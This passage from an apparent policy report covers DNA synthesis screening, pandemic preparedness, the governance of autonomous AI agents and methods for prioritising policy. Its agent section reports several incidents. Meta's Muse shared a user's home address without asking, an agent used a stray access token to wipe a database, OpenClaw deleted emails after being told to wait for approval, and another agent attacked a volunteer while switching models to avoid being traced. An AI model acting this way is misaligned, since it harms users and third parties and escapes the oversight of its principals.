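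Open-weight developers could build in a harder-to-remove safeguard by leaving dangerous biology out of their models' training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues did this with a small model and found that it lost little general ability and still lacked the dangerous knowledge after a good deal of later training on the missing subjects. The model could still use such information if somebody supplied it. This approach would make much difference only if most of the leading open-weight developers adopted it, which would take coordination.

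The experts in the 2025 survey who thought safeguards could remove most of the risk AI adds assumed that the most capable models would stay closed. Keeping those models closed now limits access to only the newest abilities, and only for some months. The delay is still useful if governments use it to control the materials needed for biological weapons and to strengthen public health.

### Screening orders for DNA

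Even with detailed instructions from an AI model, an attacker still has to obtain biological material. Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to specification. These companies can compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists built a virus from chemicals. Companies then developed screening software for voluntary use.

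The US government first used its research funding to make screening more than voluntary. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that screened. A presidential order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new terms:

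- Federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
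- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One scientist's violation can count against a whole university.

The penalties give universities a strong reason to comply. NIST will now test suppliers' screening by posing as a dangerous customer, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers' word that they screened. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

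The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and an attacker would probably be among them. Many suppliers may screen every customer because they also serve universities, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy, quotes three American experts who welcome it but see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT is concerned that it exempts very short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it applies only in the United States, does not require anyone to replace benchtop machines already in use, and does not address other ways of altering organisms. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST has the money to do so much work so quickly.

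Reporting suspicious orders may matter as much as refusing them. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen orders by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen, those that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, and a buyer cannot tell which suppliers are careless, a single dangerous order has a 72% chance of being stopped (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who tries three suppliers then has a 63% chance of succeeding if suppliers only refuse orders (1 − 0.72³). If suppliers also report the orders they refuse, and police stop the buyer after the first refusal, the buyer's chance is 28%, the same as with a single order. But a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid screening altogether, so Monrad and colleagues want that information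 kept vague.

Congress could extend screening to every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would make this mandatory, with audits and adversarial tests (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). A House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the House bill with a Senate bill and pass the result early in its next term, because neither is likely to pass before the current term ends in January.

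A law requiring companies to screen DNA orders is more likely to pass than most AI laws. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American companies that make DNA. The DNA makers have a commercial reason to support a law, since those that screen compete with rivals that save money by not screening. The AI companies would get a safety measure paid for mostly by another industry.

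A screening law that bound only American suppliers would still let buyers abroad order from foreign suppliers that don't screen. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and member governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by making it a condition of selling to American customers. Foreign suppliers that want those customers would then have to screen at least some of their orders. Closing the route worldwide would still require action by many governments, so worldwide closure is coordination-dependent.

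Screening may also become less effective. Monrad and colleagues accept that it could work less well than they had hoped, even though they work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that campaigns for screening and helped to pay for the Active Site trial. New laboratory methods already make screening inadequate on its own, and AI agents may defeat some current checks unless suppliers improve them. As far as Monrad and colleagues know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They have begun to look at other suppliers, such as companies that do laboratory work for customers. If these efforts fail and benchtop machines become common, access to DNA could move from actor-dependent to nearly robust within several years.

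### Preparing for an outbreak

Preparedness, such as having vaccines, is a form of adaptation. It works whether the attacker used a closed AI model, an open one or none.

Developing a vaccine faster can save many lives. Chinese scientists published the genome of the covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later. Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths. This estimate assumes that factories could have made enough doses and governments could have delivered them, so research money alone would not have been enough.

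Someone who doubts that AI makes a biological attack much more likely could support the same budget for preparedness as someone who fears one. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If a natural pandemic of that size came once every 50 years, it would kill an average of 300,000 people a year, about 20 times the 14,000 in Righetti's main scenario for AI-assisted attacks. Measures that halved the deaths from any epidemic would therefore save far more people from natural diseases than from weapons. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness to protect against both.

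*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats readiness as a deterrent as well. A government has less reason to use a biological weapon if its enemy can contain the outbreak quickly. Such deterrence should work better on governments than on a cult that wants to end the world.

A single government can do much of this for its own people, for example by testing sewage for new viruses, storing good masks and paying factories to keep spare capacity. A country's death toll therefore depends largely on what its own government does, although a disease still spreading abroad will keep coming back. The United States has much left to do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the present US system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

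Governments can also easily cut spending on preparedness, because voters seldom notice when an epidemic is prevented. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, even though mRNA technology produced the first covid vaccine authorised in Britain. A later government could fund the work again, but it would have to rebuild research teams that had taken years to assemble.

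## How far could policy change the spread and conduct of autonomous AI agents?

An *AI agent* carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software, accounts or money, so its mistakes can do harm before anyone notices them, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. Policy has little influence on whether people can get agents, but much more on what agents may do without asking and how much damage their mistakes cause.

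| Part of the problem | Outcome | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | By the end of 2027, anyone can download everything they need to run a capable agent at home | Robust |
| Use | In 2028, 50 million Americans have an agent that can spend their money | Coordination-dependent |
| Traceability | In 2028, a shop can find out who is responsible for most of the agents that visit its website | Coordination-dependent |
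| Permissions | In 2027, Meta's agent gives a user's home address to a stranger without asking | Actor-dependent |
| Harm | In 2028, one faulty update to a popular agent costs its users more than $100 million | Actor-dependent |

### The agents people use now

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in September 2026. According to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within a month and a half, and about a quarter of them use it on any given day. They use it most often for shopping, and their average purchase is over $200.

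OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, the same month. Each Dot works in a browser on a separate computer in the cloud, and OpenAI offers plug-ins for over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Consumers at first needed a $100-a-month subscription, because Dots take a lot of computing power to run. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to people who pay $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). One of OpenAI's newer models does the harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of the model Dots started with. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and plans to keep it free for most people. The cost of agents is falling fast, and it has probably limited their spread more than any law so far.

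A single company can delay an agent but cannot keep agents rare. OpenAI postponed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day before it launched its Dots agents, as TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports. Dots launched on the existing model instead, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. Consumers in Europe got Dots nine weeks after Americans did, though it is unclear whether European rules were the reason. If Meta withdrew its agent, Muse, users could switch to Dots or a similar agent from the start-up Instinct.

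Some people run agents that no company controls. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published a free AI agent now called OpenClaw in November 2025, and it became very popular two months later. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and works with almost any language model, including open-weight ones. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, and he handed the project to a foundation. In March, Chinese authorities told banks and state agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, while some local governments in China offered subsidies to companies that built on it. Employers can enforce such a ban on their own machines, but nobody can recall the copies people have installed on private computers.

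### What has gone wrong

In late September, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*). A few days after the sale, it was still unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones Robb had already given it, according to Sood (2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). If Robb had given permission without realising it, Meta would need to change what Muse asks users at the start, not just repair a fault.

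In internal posts quoted in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Meta employees also reported that Muse had gone into encrypted personal messages, made up information about purchases and sent users chats that seemed meant for other people.

Agents that write software can do more damage in less time. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the Cursor coding tool deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The company's founder said the agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. The token let anyone who had it delete everything the company kept with its cloud host, including the backups.

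Telling an agent to ask first does not always work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Her inbox was so large that the software had shortened its record of the conversation, losing her instruction. Read-only access to the account would have prevented the deletions even with the instruction missing.

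These cases do not show how common such failures are, and no developer publishes a rate. But even a very low rate would produce many incidents. If Muse took four actions a day for each of its 2.5 million daily users, and one action in 100,000 went seriously wrong, there would be 100 serious failures a day.

### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each, such as test results and outside reviews, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found outside testing for only three. Four agents had no documented way for a user to stop them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls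 safety disclosure "dangerously lagging".

Some developers may have safeguards they do not write about. The researchers did not test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. The data stop at the end of 2025, before Muse and Dots existed.

Legislators could improve disclosure fairly easily, since publishing a test result takes few resources and most agent developers are American companies. California and New York require safety plans from companies that train frontier models. But a company that builds an agent on another company's model can fall outside both laws, even though it decides which accounts the agent can use and when the agent must ask for approval.

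### Where an agent needs somebody else's system

An agent can do little without other people's systems, and the owners of those systems can impose conditions. Someone who runs an agent at home depends on fewer of these owners, but still depends on some.

| System | What its owner can do | Can a self-hosted agent avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Refuse requests, look for abuse, close accounts | Yes, with an open-weight model |
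| Cloud host | Keep records, delay deletions, shut the agent down | Yes, on a home computer |
| Account login | Limit what a token allows, or cancel it | Only for tasks that need no account |
| Website | Block agents, or ask for proof that a person is present | Often, by looking like an ordinary browser |
| Payment network | Cap spending, ask for confirmation, reverse charges | Not for card payments; partly with cryptocurrency |

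Model providers seem to be the strongest point of control over agents, because nearly all the agents in the index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most OpenClaw users have also rented a model from a large company instead of running their own. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate plans for OpenClaw, which made the agent much more expensive for heavy users. Those users could still pay for each use or switch to another model, and providers' control is weakening because open-weight models are now good enough for many errands.

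Payments are harder to avoid. In Muse's first week, Meta had to work with the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits, because people were buying more than either company had expected. The limits therefore restricted what agents could spend, although both companies had a commercial reason to raise them.

Meta is also working on a version of Muse whose content even Meta cannot see. This would protect users' privacy but make it harder for Meta to notice a misbehaving agent. Banks, shops and cloud hosts would then have to catch more failures. Some of them can do this easily. After the nine-second deletion, for instance, the cloud host added a delay before such deletions take effect.

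A developer can greatly limit the harm from its own mistakes by releasing changes gradually. Suppose a faulty update made each user's agent waste $200 before anyone stopped it. Muse's 2.5 million daily users would lose $500 million if Meta released the update to all of them at once, but $5 million if Meta tried it on 1% of them first.

### Finding out whose agent it is

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a popular charting program. Nobody could tell who was running it. The operator later came forward anonymously and said that the agent had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything it did.

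*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that society needs shared systems outside the agents to deal with such problems. Some would link an agent's actions to a person or company. Others would govern how agents interact with one another and with websites, or help people detect and undo harmful actions.

One way to identify an agent is to sign its messages:

1. The developer creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key.
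2. Its software uses the secret key to add a signature to every request that the agent sends to a website.
3. The website checks the signature against the public key. The check fails if the request came from somebody else or if anyone has altered the signed parts.

Of the 30 agents in the index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did this. Six imitated the Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses, which makes them hard to distinguish from human visitors. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people they were dealing with AI.

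A signature identifies the product but not the customer using it, so a shop that was defrauded would still have to ask OpenAI, perhaps through a court, whose agent had placed the order. There may be nobody to ask about a self-hosted agent. Websites could require every agent to carry proof of a verified owner, but this would also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists and dissidents.

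No developer can make its agents traceable on its own, because signatures are useless unless websites check them. Developers also have a reason not to sign, since a website can block a signed agent more easily than a disguised one. They will want to sign only if enough websites and payment companies treat signed agents better. Visa took a step towards this in October 2025 with a protocol that lets shops recognise approved shopping agents by their signatures.

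### Can a website refuse an agent?

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, has begun to settle what websites may do about AI agents. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself and broke the site's terms of service. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law.

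In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising. On 4 August an appeals court lifted the order. FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left its August ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

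The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon. So the judges treated the agent as a tool and concluded that the person using it had accessed Amazon's computers (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

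The ruling is not a final judgment, and Amazon can still sue for breach of its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that courts might treat an agent differently if it has more autonomy or if its maker's servers contact the website directly, and warns that agents that do not go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. Muse and Dots both run on cloud computers, so they may have less protection than Comet. This risk gives developers a reason to avoid direct connections from their own servers. If they route agents through customers' computers instead, as already happens with self-hosted agents, websites will find it harder to tell agents from people.

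A broad right to exclude agents would let websites block dangerous software, but it would also let a dominant shop block its rivals' agents. Civil-liberties groups urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the hacking laws, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Congress could seek a compromise, such as letting websites refuse any agent that hides what it is but barring them from refusing an identified agent merely because a competitor made it. This rule would also give developers a reason to sign their agents' requests.

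### Who pays for an agent's mistakes?

Calling an agent a tool suggests that its user should be responsible for what it does. But the appeals court was interpreting hacking laws and did not decide who pays for damage. Robb could hardly have expected Muse to invite a stranger to his house. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The buyer who made a wasted trip to Robb's house might then have a claim against Meta, though it would probably be too small to justify a lawsuit.

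Liability matters mainly because it changes what developers do beforehand. A developer that cares only about money will add a safeguard if

*cost of the safeguard < harm prevented × share of that harm the developer pays for*

Suppose that asking users to confirm every sale would cost Meta $5 million a year in lost business and prevent $20 million of harm. If victims can recover only 10% of their losses from Meta, the safeguard saves the company $2 million in damages, which is less than it costs, but at 50% it saves $10 million and is worth adding. Meta could realistically lose revenue this way, since it plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases made through Muse. The share that victims recover depends on whether they can trace the agent and prove what it did, so liability works better when agents are identifiable and keep records.

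European countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data without proving that the maker was careless. The directive exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which probably covers many self-hosted agents. Compensation may also be hard to get if the operator is anonymous, the model's developer is in another country, or the volunteers who wrote the agent have little money.

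Strict liability could also discourage useful products, or bankrupt a small company before it paid its victims. Governments could require developers to carry insurance, as they do with drivers. Insurers would then have their own reasons to ask for safety tests.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Hugging Face, rank AI systems by how much control people hand over to them. The scale runs from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to systems that write and run new code without limits that people have set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that developers should not build systems at the highest level.

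The argument against restricting autonomous agents is that they are too useful to give up, so somebody will build them anyway. The prediction that people will build them has largely come true. Coding agents write and run their own code every day, and OpenClaw gives anyone the same ability for free. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet and another browser agent gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had started.

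However, an agent can be very useful without being fully autonomous. A shopping agent that never asks for approval has only a small advantage over one that sometimes does, so Barnett and colleagues' argument about irreplaceable advantages hardly applies to shopping agents. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and its user spends ten seconds approving each, the approvals take about 33 minutes. If it asks only about the five actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, they take less than a minute.

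Asking users for approval less often may also make them more careful. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless, but people who approve almost every request are likely to stop reading them.

The case for full autonomy is stronger where speed decides who wins, as in financial trading or defending a network against automated attacks. A bank whose software waits for human approval may lose to faster rivals, so few banks would accept a strict approval rule unless it bound their rivals too. Human approval is therefore closer to coordination-dependent in these contests, whereas for consumer purchases it is actor-dependent.

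### Why early defaults may last

Most people keep a product's default settings. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, although users can switch in seconds. Agents' default settings will therefore matter more than the options they offer. OpenAI has made some cautious choices. Dots do unprompted background research with read-only tools, users must change passwords themselves, and the feature is off for large organisations until an administrator turns it on. OpenAI could quickly reverse any of these choices if customers preferred a rival's agent that asked for approval less often.

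Technical standards are harder to reverse, because many companies build on them. Engineers designed the basic system for sending email in 1982 without any check on who had sent a message, and spammers have exploited this ever since. Engineers later developed signatures that show which organisation a message comes from, but many senders did not use them. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use them or risk having their messages rejected. A few large shops and payment companies could require similar signatures from agents, and this would be far easier now than after thousands of businesses have built their systems around agents that nobody can identify.

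## When does such a sorting mislead, and how should it be used?

Sorting outcomes into robust, coordination-dependent and actor-dependent gives a list that goes out of date. For example, shops and payment companies could still require AI agents to identify themselves at fairly low cost in 2026, but doing so may be very expensive by 2030. The list can also be wrong from the start, because the people who make it may have something to sell, judge past events with hindsight, or assume that politics will stay as it is.

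### Control gets harder as knowledge grows

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in 1980, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow".

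American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because lead stopped engines from knocking. Oil refiners and car makers then designed their products around it. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The delay was only partly due to ignorance. Some doctors warned about the lead in the 1920s, but they could not yet prove what small doses would do to the public.

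Generative AI has followed a similar pattern over a much shorter period. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that the technology spread faster than governments could make policy for it, and that many risks became clear only after companies had deployed it widely.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions where people would notice a mistake quickly and could undo it cheaply. For example, a hospital that tries AI on some of its X-rays can go back if the software misses tumours, as long as it has not dismissed its radiologists. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests another approach, which is to predict as early as possible how people might live with a technology under different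 rules.

Legislators sometimes have good reason to act before they are certain of a harm. Suppose making AI agents sign their requests would cost businesses $10 million now, or $100 million once they have built their systems around anonymous agents. If there is a 30% chance that signatures will prove necessary, waiting costs $30 million on average. Acting now is cheaper if that chance is above 10%. However, legislators who act early may choose the wrong standard, so they should make the rule easy to revise.

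Anyone who sorts outcomes should date each judgement and name the events that would reopen it. For an outcome that depends on keeping a model private, one such event would be the release of an open-weight model with the same abilities.

### Who gains when people call AI unstoppable?

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often called AI unstoppable and used this to argue that laws to limit its spread were neither possible nor desirable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" because anyone could read the algorithms and send software around the world.

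Dally was right about software, and his argument supports the claim that basic AI software will spread. But it doesn't support the claim that governments have no influence over who can train the most capable models. The chips that train the largest models have to be physically shipped, and the US government was already restricting exports of Nvidia's best ones when he spoke.

Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's view. The hearings show that senators shared it, but not who persuaded whom. Senator Cory Booker used the genie image at the first hearing, four months before Dally did. Leach also finds an assumption of inevitability in the testimony of OpenAI's Sam Altman, though Leach acknowledges that Altman never stated it. At that hearing Altman proposed a government agency to license the most capable models, so a person can expect AI to arrive and still ask for strict rules.

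Leach observes that companies seem to contradict themselves when they call AI unstoppable and also warn that regulation could stifle it. The two claims are compatible if somebody will build the technology anyway and American rules affect only whether Americans do. But then the rules do change which country's companies lead, which is an important outcome.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Unlike a bystander, Blumenthal could have introduced a bill to pause development, so his prediction helped to make itself true.

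People who distrust the industry can also treat AI's course as settled. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examined one text from each of three camps: people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, "accelerationists" who want to develop it as fast as possible, and critics who focus on its present harms. They argue that all three narrow the debate by presenting AI's path as fixed. Their evidence is weaker for the first and third camps, whose texts assume that somebody has a choice. The text about extinction calls for governments to halt AI or regulate it strictly, and the critics' text defends people's right to refuse harmful systems.

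A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a claim of inevitability, but it does not make the claim false. A reader can check the claim by restating it as an outcome with a date and then going through the policy levers that might change that outcome. The speaker's actions are also evidence. A company that spends heavily to defeat a rule presumably expects the rule to change something, even if only its own costs.

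### Why past events look inevitable

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told each group a different ending, then asked how likely each ending had been beforehand. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told was true. This hindsight bias can make a technology that spread look unstoppable, and one that governments restrained look easy to restrain.

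The success of the CFC ban, for example, now seems almost inevitable because the big producers could make substitutes. But DuPont cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it only a few years later. An observer in 1983 would have had good reason to doubt that the world could give up CFCs within two decades.

The remedy is to use forecasts that people wrote down before the event. Forecasters can score these with the *Brier score*:

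*score = (p − o)²*

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a law a 20% chance of passing scores 0.64 if it passes, and can't later claim to have expected it. The method is limited for judging policies because, if a forecaster estimates how likely an outcome is with a law and without it, events can test only one of the two estimates.

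### Political limits that later moved

Before September 2001, American airlines hired private companies to screen their passengers. Within ten weeks of the 11 September attacks, Congress had made screening a federal responsibility and created a new agency to run it. An analyst who called this politically infeasible in August would have been right at the time, but the attacks made it feasible before the end of the year.

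Political limits on AI policy have also moved, though less dramatically. Blumenthal dismissed a pause in 2023. Three years later, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It may never pass, but legislators can now debate the text of a restriction that seemed out of the question then.

Physical and political obstacles should therefore go in separate columns. Congress cannot recall an open-weight model from private computers, but a disaster or an election could produce the votes for a licensing law. For each political obstacle, it helps to note what would remove it and to prepare for that moment. *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly that governments should keep their options open, because AI might transform society within ten years and nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. Drafting a law or training inspectors costs little compared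 with improvising after a catastrophe, when legislators may pass whatever is ready.

### Treating every outcome as a choice

People who reject inevitability can make the opposite mistake of putting all their effort into prevention. In the early 1980s the authorities in Edinburgh tried to discourage heroin use partly by making needles hard to get. People who injected heroin shared needles instead, and by 1986 about half of the users tested at one local medical practice had HIV. The following year Britain began setting up needle exchanges, which reduce the harm to people who will inject anyway.

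A government could repeat this mistake by relying on a treaty to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of downloadable models and spending nothing on masks and vaccines. Planners can avoid it by asking, for every outcome, what they would need if prevention failed, and paying for some of that now.

### Which outcome deserves effort first?

Knowing which outcomes policy can change does not show which ones deserve the most effort. Many charitable funders compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN), an approach that Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out a more precise version, which the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt developed in 2014:

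- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Tractability resembles responsiveness, but it measures the effect of adding resources rather than the effect of using a particular lever.

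Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-related catastrophe that would destroy a billion years of healthy life. The expected loss is then 10 million healthy years a year. Suppose also that AI-written spam does as much harm each year as losing 1,000 healthy years, and that the world spends $100 million a year on each problem. If doubling the spending would end the spam but reduce the expected harm from the catastrophe by only 0.1%, the extra money would still save 10,000 healthy years a year if spent on the catastrophe, compared with 1,000 if spent on spam.

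| | Catastrophe | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (healthy years saved per 1% solved) | 100,000 | 10 |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more resources) | 0.001 | 1 |
| Neglectedness (% more resources per extra $1 million) | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy years saved per extra $1 million | 100 | 10 |

The catastrophe is a thousand times harder to change, but the stakes are 10,000 times as high, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good there.

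*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, does the same calculation with points. Two extra points represent a tenfold difference, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. On its tables, the catastrophe gets 10 points for scale, 2 for solvability and 6 for neglectedness, for a total of 18. The spam gets 2, 8 and 6, for a total of 16.

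Stakes may often matter more than changeability in such comparisons. In 80,000 Hours' tables, scale varies by a factor of 100 million. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* estimates that tractability in practice varies by a factor of only about 100 to 1,000. But that estimate is for whole problems, and a single intervention can achieve nothing. If no feasible use of a funder's money would reduce a catastrophe, the catastrophe's importance is irrelevant to the funding decision.

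The ranking can also depend on how narrowly someone defines the problems. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. A narrow description can likewise make an outcome look easier to change. The formula also works best when each extra dollar achieves a little less than the one before. Laws are different because a campaign that wins 59 of the 60 Senate votes it needs may achieve nothing, and the next dollar might then achieve more than any other.

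The least certain input is the probability of the catastrophe. If it were 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the two problems would tie, and below that the spam would come first. Experts' estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic differ by much more than a factor of ten. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that this kind of cost-benefit analysis is not viable for AI risk. They argue that the probabilities reflect only personal judgement, because there is no set of similar past events or precise model to base them on. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if key assumptions turned out to be wrong.

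This is good advice where such policies exist, but a government cannot use it to divide a limited budget between them, because any division implies some view of which dangers are more likely or worse. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the calculation with high and low estimates and rely on the ranking only if it stays the same.

### Preventing harm or preparing for it

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path to harm into five steps. Somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Most proposals for managing advanced AI act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the other three. If criminals use AI to attack a hospital's computers, for example, the options include:

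- *avoidance*, which makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, such as agreements to prosecute attackers across borders
- *defence*, which stops the attack from succeeding, such as using AI to find and repair flaws first
- *remedy*, which limits the damage afterwards, such as backup power and practised repair plans.

Whether a measure counts as prevention or adaptation depends on the outcome. Repairing software flaws, for example, prevents break-ins, but it is an adaptation to the spread of hacking tools.

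Bernardi and colleagues want both approaches but expect restrictions on AI systems to become less practical. In 2020 OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million worth of computing power to train GPT-3, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a rule against building a given capability has to cover more developers, including smaller ones. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical students.

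Preparation also insures against the failure of prevention. If prevention cuts the probability of a harm by a share *a* and preparation cuts its severity by a share *b*, then

*remaining expected harm = (1 − a) × (1 − b)*

as a share of the original. With *a* at 30% and *b* at 50%, 35% of the harm remains. If prevention fails completely, preparation still halves the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further by centring policy on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, partly because such limits leave society exposed if someone leaks or steals a model. Limits also concentrate the market, and if thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all.

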